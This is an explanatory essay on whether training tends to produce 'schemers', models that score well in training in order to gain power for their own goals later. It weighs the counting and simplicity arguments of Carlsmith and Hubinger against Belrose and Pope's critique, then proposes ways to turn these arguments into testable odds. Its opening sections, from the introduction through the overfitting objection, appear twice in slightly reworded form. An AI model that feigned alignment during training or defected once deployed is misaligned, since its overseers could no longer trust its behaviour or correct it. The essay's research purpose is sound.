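# Testing arguments about which goals AI systems learn with quantitative theories of training

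## The arguments about which goals training selects

A goal-selection argument is an argument that training will tend to give an AI system one kind of goal rather than another. People who worry about advanced AI use such arguments to predict that a system could score well throughout training and still pursue something its designers never intended. Most of the debate concerns two of them. A counting argument starts from how many goals of each kind would do well in training. A simplicity argument rests on two claims, that training favours simpler solutions and that the unintended goals are simpler. Critics reply that the same reasoning gives plainly false predictions about ordinary machine learning.

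### How training works, and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function f(x; θ). Here x is the input (an image, a passage of text) and θ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large language model may have a trillion. Engineers choose a loss, L(θ), which measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want. Then they run stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of data, computes how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter moved a little, and shifts all the parameters slightly downhill:

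θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L_batch(θ_old)

Here ∇L_batch is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size. A large run may repeat this step a million times or more.

In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a numerical reward instead of correct answers. The system acts in an environment and receives rewards. The update then makes actions that led to high reward more probable and other actions less probable. Chatbot developers typically use both methods, first training a network to predict text and then rewarding it for responses that people rate highly.

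No one writes a goal into the network. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, stressed in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the loss engineers train a model on is distinct from the objective the model learns to follow internally. The two can differ because the training data are finite. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a classifier trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. It could learn to sort by colour or by form, and either rule gets a perfect score. It becomes clear which rule the classifier has learned only when someone swaps the colours, and in practice it is colour.

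The same thing happens with agents. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right. Collecting the coin was the intended goal, the one the designers wanted the agent to pursue. Going right was a proxy goal, one that earns the same or nearly the same score in training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there.

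Since the data fit both rules, something else must determine which one the model learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training method produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. All the arguments below are claims about the inductive bias of SGD.

People worry most about schemers, which are models that perform well in training as a means to gaining power later, for goals of their own. More ordinary testing would not expose a competent schemer, because it would give the right answers on those tests too. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines at length whether training would produce such a model. Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25%, given that developers use standard methods to train a coherently goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level and understands its own situation.

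### The counting argument

The argument, as Carlsmith sets it out, runs like this:

1. Several kinds of model would earn high reward in training. One pursues the intended goal, another a proxy goal very close to it, another wants the reward itself, and another is a schemer.
2. The kinds other than the schemer need fairly specific goals. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to value gold coins, or something that goes along with them almost perfectly, or the reward for getting them.
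3. A schemer can have nearly any goal that reaches beyond the current episode, meaning the stretch of activity that training scores. It might want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness. Each of these gives it the same reason to perform well now, provided that performing well really is a good route to power.
4. So there are "more" schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
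5. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The problem is the step from 4 to 5, which Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument and does not accept as it stands. On its most natural reading, the argument assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any individual high-scoring model, but these models differ in ways that could affect which one SGD selects. Suppose Bob went out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob strongly prefers Mexican food, the ratio is little help in guessing where he ate. If you have no idea what he prefers, it is unclear whether to assign equal probability to each restaurant or to each cuisine.

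Training may also easily overcome a large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. In an example from Carlsmith, who acknowledges that the figures are invented, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and one step of gradient descent can halve the space of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps, a tiny fraction of a million-step training run, would then cancel the non-schemer goals' whole disadvantage. No one knows how many halvings a real step achieves for this purpose, but the example shows that we can't predict which goals training will produce from their ratio alone, however large, without also specifying how strongly training selects among them.

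Carlsmith is moved instead by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways a model could end up a schemer and still get high reward, so unless someone has a strong explanation of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still makes the possibility robust, but it no longer fixes a probability. Carlsmith calls this version "unprincipled and informal" and wonders whether it persuades only because people in the field talk about scheming so much. A footnote adds that the space of possible goals looks infinite, so "count" is a stand-in for a measure. Nobody had specified this measure, a rule that would assign sizes to sets of possibilities.

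### Simplicity and speed

A simplicity argument at least relies on a preference that SGD might have, which is a preference for simple solutions. This would give schemers an advantage, because almost any long-term goal can motivate a schemer and SGD can select the simplest one, whereas a model with the intended goal must have that specific goal.

The simplicity argument depends heavily on what "simple" means. Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the network implements. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm, because SGD has a limited number to allocate, and a model that uses fewer on its goal can use the rest to earn more reward. Carlsmith also warns against using "simpler" to mean "more probable beforehand", because that would make the argument true by definition.

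Carlsmith roughly calculates how many parameters a schemer would save. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would save less than that, because it also has to understand honesty, if only to fake it. It saves only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts and labels them efficiently, an average label takes no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

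If SGD selected the simplest long-term goal regardless of what training was about, a model trained on gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen because that was the simplest goal available. Carlsmith doubts this, and most stories about schemers give them goals with some link to their training. But if relevance to training makes a goal simpler to adopt, then the intended goal also becomes simpler to adopt, since it is about as relevant as a goal can be.

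Speed counts against schemers, because a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and has to keep checking for chances to defect. A model that simply has the intended goal does neither. Hubinger agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs whatever schemers gain in simplicity, but no one has put the two in units that would allow a comparison.

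### Hubinger's version

Hubinger's talk has its own counting argument, which uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values exactly, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, because he fears hell. There is only one way to be a Christ, but several ways to be a Luther, since one can point to the Bible in different ways. There are the most ways to be a Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything at all.

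Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure, and a goal. All kinds of model need the same understanding of the world and the same skill at getting things done, so they differ only in the length of the goal. The description of the intended goal gets longer as the task gets more complicated, while the shortest goal that would produce a schemer stays the same length. If the task is complicated enough, the schemer is therefore the simpler model.

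Counting and simplicity are the same consideration if the things counted are programs. Each string of L bits can be read as a program. If an algorithm needs only the first k bits and the computer ignores the rest, the other L − k bits can take any values. So 2^(L−k) strings implement that algorithm, a share of 2^(−k) of the total, and every bit an algorithm saves doubles its share. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, equated counting with simplicity in the discussion that followed *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), the main critique of these arguments.

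This means that the importance of Carlsmith's fifty parameters depends on which account of training is right. Needing fifty fewer parameters makes a negligible difference in a trillion-parameter model, but if those parameters are treated as fifty bits in a count of programs, needing fewer of them multiplies a goal's weight by 2^50, roughly a million billion.

### The objection from overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope begin their critique with a parody. In it, networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that overfit, meaning they merely memorise their training data, can do anything on inputs they have not seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to select one.

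They worked through the numbers for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of conceivable functions from pairs to sums is 19,999^100,000,000, which is about 430 million digits long. Requiring correct answers on the 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those digits. A function drawn uniformly at random from the remaining ones would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting any given unseen problem right, yet the real network generalised to unseen problems. Larger networks can express more functions, so the parody implies that they should generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

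Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere, and Belrose and Pope support this with work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These "poisoned" networks got near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new data. They were also close, in parameter space, to the network that ordinary SGD found, which scored 98.5% on the test. Since SGD found a good solution despite the bad ones nearby, I think a uniform draw over functions is very hard to defend.

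## The arguments about which goals training selects

A goal-selection argument is an argument that training will tend to give an AI system one kind of goal and not another. People who worry about advanced AI use such arguments to predict that a system could score well throughout training and still pursue a goal its designers never intended. Most of the debate concerns two of them. A counting argument is based on how many goals of each kind would do well in training. A simplicity argument is based on the claims that training favours simpler solutions and that the unintended goals are simpler. Critics reply that the same reasoning gives plainly false predictions when applied to ordinary machine learning.

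### How training works, and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function f(x; θ). Here x is the input (an image, a passage of text) and θ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a large language model may have a trillion. Engineers choose a loss, L(θ), which measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want. Then they run stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of data, computes how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter moved a little, and shifts all the parameters slightly downhill:

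θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L_batch(θ_old)

The symbol ∇L_batch is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size. A large run may repeat the step a million times or more.

In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a numerical reward rather than from correct answers. It acts in an environment, and the update makes actions that led to high reward more probable and other actions less probable. Chatbot developers typically use both methods, first training a network to predict text and then rewarding it for responses that people rate highly.

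No one writes a goal into the network. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, stressed in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the loss engineers train a model on is distinct from the objective the model learns to follow internally. The two can differ because the training data are finite. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a classifier that sees blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. It could learn to sort by colour or by form, and either rule gets a perfect score. The rule it has learned, which in practice is colour, becomes clear only when someone swaps the colours.

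The same thing happens with agents. Researchers trained one to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right. Collecting the coin was the intended goal, and going right was a proxy goal, meaning one that earns the same or nearly the same score in training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there.

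Both rules fit the data, so something else must determine which one training selects. A training method's inductive bias is whatever makes it produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. All the arguments below are claims about the inductive bias of SGD.

The case that worries people most is a schemer, a model that performs well in training as a means to gaining power later, for goals of its own. More ordinary testing would not expose a competent schemer, because it would give the right answers on those tests too. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a probability of about 25% that training would produce a schemer, given that developers use standard methods to train a coherently goal-directed system that is somewhat better than human level and understands its own situation.

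### The counting argument

The argument, as Carlsmith sets it out, runs like this:

1. Several kinds of model would earn high reward in training. One pursues the intended goal, another a proxy goal very close to it, another wants the reward itself, and another is a schemer.
2. The models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals. If training rewards collecting gold coins, such a model has to value gold coins, or something that goes along with them almost perfectly, or the reward for getting them.
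3. A schemer can have nearly any goal that reaches beyond the current episode, meaning the stretch of activity that training scores. It might want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness. Each of these gives it the same reason to perform well now, provided that performing well really is a good route to power.
4. So there are "more" schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
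5. So, other things equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

The problem is the inference from 4 to 5, which Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument and does not accept as it stands. On its most natural reading, it assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any individual high-scoring model, but these models differ in ways that could affect which one SGD selects. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he strongly prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide to where he ate. If nobody knows what he prefers, it is unclear whether to assign equal probability to each restaurant or to each cuisine.

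A ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals, however large, can't predict which goals training will produce without an estimate of how strongly training selects. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the space of remaining goals, a hundred extra steps would cancel the other goals' disadvantage, and a hundred steps is very little in a run of a million. Carlsmith is open about having invented the ratio, and no one knows how many halvings a real step achieves for this purpose.

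Carlsmith is moved by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. It holds that there seem to be many ways a model could end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong explanation of why training would avoid them. The number of goals still makes the possibility more robust, but it no longer fixes a probability. Carlsmith calls this version "unprincipled and informal" and wonders whether it persuades only because people in the field talk about scheming so much. A footnote adds that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so "count" stands in for a measure (a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities), which the report does not specify.

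### Simplicity and speed

A simplicity argument at least rests on a bias that SGD might have. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so SGD can give a schemer whichever is simplest, whereas there is only one intended goal. If training favours simple solutions, this gives schemers an advantage.

The argument depends heavily on what "simple" means. Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm the network implements. Carlsmith prefers the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm, because SGD has to divide a limited number of parameters among different functions, and a model that uses fewer to represent its goal can use the rest to get more reward. Carlsmith also warns against using "simpler" to mean merely "more probable beforehand", which would make the argument true by definition.

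For a rough estimate of how many parameters a schemer would save, Carlsmith supposes that a model has a trillion parameters and uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. It can save only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts and labels them efficiently, an average label takes no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

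If SGD selected the simplest long-term goal regardless of what training was about, a model trained on gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen because that goal happened to be the simplest. Carlsmith doubts this, and most stories about schemers give them goals with some link to their training. But if relevance to training makes a goal simpler to adopt, it also favours the intended goal, which is about as relevant as a goal can be.

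Speed counts against schemers, because a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and has to keep checking for chances to defect. A model that simply has the intended goal doesn't need this extra reasoning. Hubinger agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs whatever advantage they have in simplicity. This is only a guess, since nobody has measured the two in the same units.

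### Hubinger's version

Hubinger's talk contains its own counting argument, built on an analogy due to Buck Shlegeris. In the analogy, God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values exactly, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemers, because he fears hell. There is only one way to be a Christ, but there are several ways to be a Luther, since one can point to the Bible in different ways. There are many more ways to be a Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything at all.

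Hubinger pictures a model as a world model, a procedure for optimising, and a goal. Every kind of model needs the same first two parts, so models differ only in the length of the goal. The description of the intended goal gets longer as the task gets more complicated, while the shortest goal that would make a model a schemer stays the same length. For a complicated enough task, the schemer is therefore simpler than the model with the intended goal.

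Counting and simplicity amount to the same consideration if one counts programs. Each string of L bits can be read as a program. If an algorithm needs only the first k bits and the computer ignores the rest, the other L − k bits can take any values, so 2^(L−k) different strings implement that algorithm, a share of 2^(−k) of the total. An algorithm that needs one bit fewer has twice the share. Theorists call the resulting distribution, which gives shorter programs exponentially more weight, the universal prior.

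How much Carlsmith's saving of fifty parameters matters therefore depends on which account of training is right. Fifty parameters are a negligible share of a trillion-parameter model, but treated as fifty bits in a count of programs, they multiply a goal's weight by 2^50, roughly a million billion.

### The objection from overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) is the best-known case against these arguments. It begins with a parody. In the parody, networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that only memorise their training data (overfit) can do anything at all on inputs they have not seen. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and SGD will probably select one of them.

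They quantify the parody argument using a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of conceivable functions from pairs to sums is 19,999^100,000,000, which is about 430 million digits long. Requiring correct answers on the 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those digits. A function drawn uniformly at random from those that remain would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting any given unseen problem right, yet the trained network generalised to unseen problems. Larger networks can express more functions, so by the parody's logic they should generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

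Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly elsewhere. These "poisoned" networks got near-perfect training scores and did no better than chance on new data. They also tended to lie close, in parameter space, to the network that ordinary SGD found, which scored 98.5% on the test. Since bad solutions existed nearby and SGD did not find them, it is very hard to defend treating training as a uniform draw over functions.

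Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome gets equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are picked uniformly along the circumference, 1/2 if a point is picked uniformly along a radius and the chord is drawn through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked uniformly over the disc. Each method picks uniformly over something different, so the problem has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

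Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also doubt that networks have separable inner goals to count. They offer another parody against the simplicity argument, in which a network that overfits could output a constant on everything outside its training set, which would be simpler than generalising. This parody is weaker because, as Carlsmith pointed out, a function that fits the training data and then outputs a constant everywhere else does not look simple.

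### The replies

Carlsmith's main answer, posted in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, is that overfitting and scheming are separate questions. Without any evidence about real networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, even though that turned out wrong. If Bob's town also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob turns out to have played golf, then counting venues gave the wrong guess about his leisure, but that is little reason to change one's guess about the restaurant. To apply the overfitting result to scheming, Belrose and Pope would have to name a property that SGD favours, that generalising networks have and that schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but a preference for simplicity may well favour schemers. Consistency between training and deployment doesn't qualify either, because a schemer pursues the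 same goal in both.

Another commenter noted that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make the coin-collecting agent go for the coin, although astronomically many stranger rules would have fit those levels equally well. This appears to support the critics, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is weak evidence about schemers because the agent could not scheme. He argues that if a system can scheme, every goal is compatible with the training data, because the best way to pursue any of them is to give the right answers for now. His argument seems correct, and it limits what evidence from small agents can establish.

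Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. When data points lie on a straight line, many programs implement that line, because a short program for it leaves room for any amount of junk code. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a learner will memorise the points because there is only one way to implement the line and countless ways to memorise them. A commenter illustrated this with numbers, treating the network as a one-megabyte program. If a lookup table for the training data takes up half of the program, 4 million bits are left free. If a general rule fits in a kilobyte, nearly 8 million bits are free, and programs containing the rule outnumber those containing the table by a factor of almost 2^4,000,000. Counting programs therefore predicts generalisation, so the parody does not refute a counting argument of this kind.

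It is less clear that the talk made this argument. "Only one Christ" sounds like a count of behaviours, and when someone asked whether "model space" meant functions or parameters, Hubinger answered that the mapping between them was not quite one to one but pretty close. The reply to the parody works only if the mapping is far from one to one. Belrose's more serious objection was that SGD adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. The claim that more settings of those parameters yield schemers than honest models is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger granted that the universal prior is wrong about deep learning in many ways, and said that one should replace it with whatever prior comes closest to deep learning and still allows theoretical reasoning.

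### What neither side supplied

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that Belrose and Pope had refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument, and that a good version exists. The good version rests on compression, or on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how much of parameter space lies close to each solution. It holds that networks generalise because compact solutions take up more of parameter space, and that training should favour a general-purpose problem-solver for the same reason, since one mechanism that accepts a goal and works out how to reach it is more compact than a separate trick for every task. The counting argument would then apply to the goals that this problem-solver could hold. Another commenter asked why a bias towards simplicity would leave the choice of goal open, when it could favour the simplest goal that fits the training.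 Wentworth conceded that nobody understands search or the biases of networks well enough to make the compression argument formal, and was sceptical that general-purpose search is compact in current architectures.

None of these positions has a measure over solutions derived from how engineers actually train networks. Such a measure would give the probability that SGD ends in a particular region of parameter space, for a given architecture, starting distribution and data set. Counting parameter settings without reference to training is not enough. In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one participant argued that among all the weights that would make a gigantic network superintelligent, only a vanishing fraction would make it friendly. The essay's author replied that among all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would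 give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

Belrose suggested looking to the neural network Gaussian process, which describes the functions very wide networks tend to compute before any training, and the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training then changes them. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument to want, but that it is hard to get from such low-level mathematics to a property like deception. Belrose had never seen anyone make such an argument and invited Hubinger to do so. Belrose and Pope gave only a few sentences to the evidence that inductive biases disfavour scheming and left the details to a future post. Neither Carlsmith's 25% nor their 0.1% comes from a calculation based on such theories.

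## Turning an argument into a prediction that could fail

Replacing guesses like these with a calculation means settling four things before seeing any results. The coin-collecting agent makes a convenient example.

1. Name the competing classes of solution, with a rule that sorts every trained network into one of them. "Goes to the coin" and "goes right" will do, with a third class for agents that do neither. "Aligned" and "misaligned" will not do until someone specifies the behaviour that separates them.
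2. Describe the training procedure: the architecture, the distribution of starting parameters, the data, the optimiser and the length of the run. A claim about SGD in general is hard to test, because every experiment uses one particular version of it.
3. Choose the measure, which gives each solution a weight before any data come in. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post that combines the main arguments about AI motives in one causal graph, objected that counting arguments are invalid without this step.
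4. State the observation that would count against the claim, as a number with a margin.

Carlsmith takes the first step carefully, describes training only in general terms, and leaves the measure open.

### The claim as odds

With those choices made, a goal-selection argument becomes a claim about a ratio. For two classes of solution, A and B:

odds of A against B = [sum over A of w(a) · F(a)] ÷ [sum over B of w(b) · F(b)]

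w is a solution's prior weight, taken from the measure. F is its fit, which is the probability the solution gives to the training data or, in reinforcement learning, some quantity that rises with reward. If the odds in favor of A are r to 1 and there are no other classes, A has probability r/(1 + r), so odds of 4 to 1 give A a probability of 80%.

The strict counting argument assumes that all w are equal and all F are equal, so only the number of solutions in each class matters. The parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes the same assumption about functions.

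It can be unclear whether a consideration belongs in w or in F. Another commenter on the behavioral selection post argued that slow reasoning can count against a model only by lowering its reward, so it belongs in the fit. On that view, also penalising slowness in the prior counts it twice. Carlsmith supports the guess that speed outweighs simplicity with the example of a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer spends ten of them deciding to play along, that uses 0.1% of its computation, while its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith admits that both effects could be too small to distinguish from noise. Using the two percentages in the formula would require knowing how many times less likely training is to select a network that wastes 0.1% of its computation, and how many times more likely it is to select one that saves 0.0001%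 of its parameters.

### How a few bits decide the answer

Suppose that one intended goal competes with 2^10 = 1,024 proxy goals, all of which fit the training data equally well. The fit then cancels out of the ratio. Suppose also that each proxy takes k more bits to describe than the intended goal, and that each extra bit halves a goal's weight. The proxies are more numerous and the intended goal is simpler, so counting and simplicity pull in opposite directions. Together, the proxies have odds of

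2^10 × 2^(−k) = 2^(10−k)

against the intended goal.

| Extra bits per proxy (k) | Odds, proxies to intended goal | Probability of a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The count is 1,024 to 1 in every row, so it can't determine the answer by itself. Knowing only that the intended goal is simpler isn't enough either, because that is true in all of the last three rows and their answers differ. The answer changes from "probably a proxy" at k = 8 to "probably the intended goal" at k = 12, a difference of four bits, which is half of what a computer typically uses to store one letter.

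Real proxies would differ in length, and a few short ones can outweigh many long ones. A single proxy one bit longer than the intended goal has half the goal's weight, which is twice the combined weight of 1,024 proxies that are twelve bits longer. The long proxies matter as a group only if their number roughly doubles with each extra bit. An investigation of whether an agent will learn a proxy should therefore start with the two or three simplest ones.

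Data can change the odds by changing the fit. Suppose the designers add levels where the coin is not on the right, and each one halves the fit of every proxy. Two such levels bring odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a proxy down to even, and four bring them to 1 to 4. A competent schemer's fit would not fall at all. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. If two motives produce the same behaviour throughout training, they have the same fit, and the odds between them depend entirely on their prior weights.

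### The choice of description language

The number k depends on the language used to describe the goals. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*. One can write out the whole play, compress it, give a command that downloads it, or just write "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows where to find a copy. The shortest description depends on what the reader already has.

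Theorists often set this problem aside because translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a constant to any description, the length of the translating program. Carlsmith doubts that the constant can always be ignored. It can't be ignored in the example above, because four bits reverse the answer and a translating program is far longer than that.

Carlsmith's own picture of how a network might store goals shows that k can depend on how the network labels its concepts. In this picture, the network keeps its concepts in a numbered list, and having a goal means pointing to an entry. If concepts that take less space to store come first, "pleasure" might be entry 15 and the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi entry 125,355. Pointing to the first takes 4 bits and pointing to the second takes 17. If the intended goal is at entry 15 and the 1,024 proxies are near entry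 125,355, k is 13 and the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the intended goal. If the network instead gives every concept a label of the same length, k is 0 and the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the proxies, even though the goals are the same.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can read any set of prior probabilities as a preference for simplicity, by choosing a language that gives probable things short descriptions and improbable things long ones. So whatever goal a network learns, someone can find a language in which that goal is simple. A simplicity argument makes a prediction only if its author fixes the language beforehand. Ideally, the author would derive the prior probabilities from the network and its starting distribution rather than from a language that people find natural.

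### Forms a prediction can take

A prediction can take at least four forms. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

The most direct prediction is the share of random seeds for which the network learns the proxy. A seed is the number that fixes a network's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. With odds of 4 to 1, about 80 of 100 agents trained from different seeds should go right, and a result of 40 would refute the prediction. This assumes that the odds describe how often training reaches each class, not how confident someone is about the outcome. If all 100 agents go right, a person who was "80% confident" in that outcome has done well, but a theory that predicted an 80% share has failed.

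A prediction can also give the amount of data at which the preferred goal switches. If going right is 20 bits simpler than going to the coin, and each level in which the two conflict reduces the fit of going right by half a bit, the switch should come at 40 such levels. Agents trained on 10 of these levels should still go right, and agents trained on 80 should go to the coin. The critical sample size in singular learning theory is a quantity of this kind.

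Some theories give only the order in which goals appear during training. One might predict that every agent will learn to go right before it starts turning towards the coin. Such a prediction needs only a ranking, not a scale for the weights, but it is easier to get right by luck. With two goals, a random guess has an even chance of being right. Five goals can appear in 120 orders, so a correct forecast of all five would be hard to attribute to luck.

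The last form of prediction is about how the odds change when the setting changes. Suppose that giving the coin its own input channel shortens the description of the intended goal by three bits and leaves the proxies' descriptions the same length. The proxies' odds should then fall by a factor of eight, from 4:1 to 1:2, and their share of seeds should fall from 80% to about 33%. This form doesn't require knowing the number of proxies or the value of k, because both cancel in the comparison between the two settings.

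### A formula that has passed some tests

Researchers have already made several of these kinds of prediction about a simpler choice than the one between goals. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. In one of its three tasks, the network sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Training uses D urns. A network can memorise the D urns and work out which one the balls come from, or it can use a general method that estimates the urn's mixture from the balls drawn so far and also works for new urns. Memorising usually gives a lower training loss, but it is more complex because the network has to store every urn.

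Their formula for the logarithm of the odds of memorising against generalising, after N training steps, is

log odds = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is how much memorising lowers the average loss, so the first term is the difference in fit, which grows during training. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two strategies, and the second term is the difference in prior weight. To estimate a strategy's complexity, the researchers compressed its code and data with several standard programs and took the smallest result. That left three free parameters: α and γ set how fast evidence builds up, and β converts compressed length into a complexity penalty for a transformer.

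Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three parameters to the outputs of networks from 11 training runs, using only some of the combinations of N and D. The formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly on the combinations the researchers had left out. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, varying network width, input length and task dimension. On a regression task, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the outputs on average.

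It also gave the point at which the preferred strategy switches. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later the loss term overtakes it and the network starts to memorise. Setting the log odds to zero gives the step at which this happens:

N* = [log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) ÷ (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The formula predicts that N* grows faster than in proportion to the number of urns, and the networks behaved that way, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve. If there are so many urns that the two strategies give nearly the same answers, ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen. To my mind, the most impressive result is one that contradicted an earlier claim by Raventós and colleagues, who had said that with enough tasks, more training only brings a network closer to generalising. The formula implies that the network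 drifts slowly towards memorising even then, and Wurgaft and colleagues found this drift.

This is good evidence that odds of this form can describe real training, but the setting favored the theory. There were only two serious candidates, and both had exact mathematical definitions, which no one has for "wants what the designers want". The fitted β falls as networks get wider, so a value fitted at one width would need adjusting for another. For the switching experiment, the researchers chose a schedule for the learning rate (the size of the training steps) partly because it made the networks follow the theory more closely. They also tested the formula only on sequences like those in training, whereas goal misgeneralization concerns behavior on inputs unlike those in training.

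### Prediction and explanation after the fact

Fitting a known result is much easier than predicting it in advance. Suppose that 80 of 100 agents go right, and someone explains this with 2^10 proxies that each need 8 extra bits. An explanation with 2^20 proxies that each need 18 extra bits fits equally well, because the odds depend only on the difference between the two exponents. Since these two numbers could have been adjusted to match any share of agents, the 80% is no evidence for the explanation. A second experiment could provide evidence if its author kept the same numbers and predicted beforehand how the share would change.

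The number of free parameters in a theory therefore matters. Three parameters can usually match three measurements whether or not the theory is true, so testing it takes at least a fourth measurement. Wurgaft and colleagues do well by this standard, with three parameters and hundreds of measured outputs. But choices that nobody writes down as parameters also count, including the compression program, the training schedule, the rule for sorting networks into classes, and the decision about which runs to discard as failures.

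Ebtekar and colleagues give an example of how choosing a family of formulas after the fact can make a formula look simpler. An unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. These observations fit the rule "leave the number unchanged", but they also fit a cubic formula that turns 0 into 9. The rule looks simpler if it is counted as one of the 361 straight lines in this number system and the cubic as one of 130,321 cubic formulas. However, the cubic also belongs to a family of just 361 formulas with the same first two terms. Ebtekar and colleagues defined that family by copying those two terms from the cubic they wanted to include. A short list of "natural" goals is suspect for the same reason if someone draws it up after seeing what the network learned.

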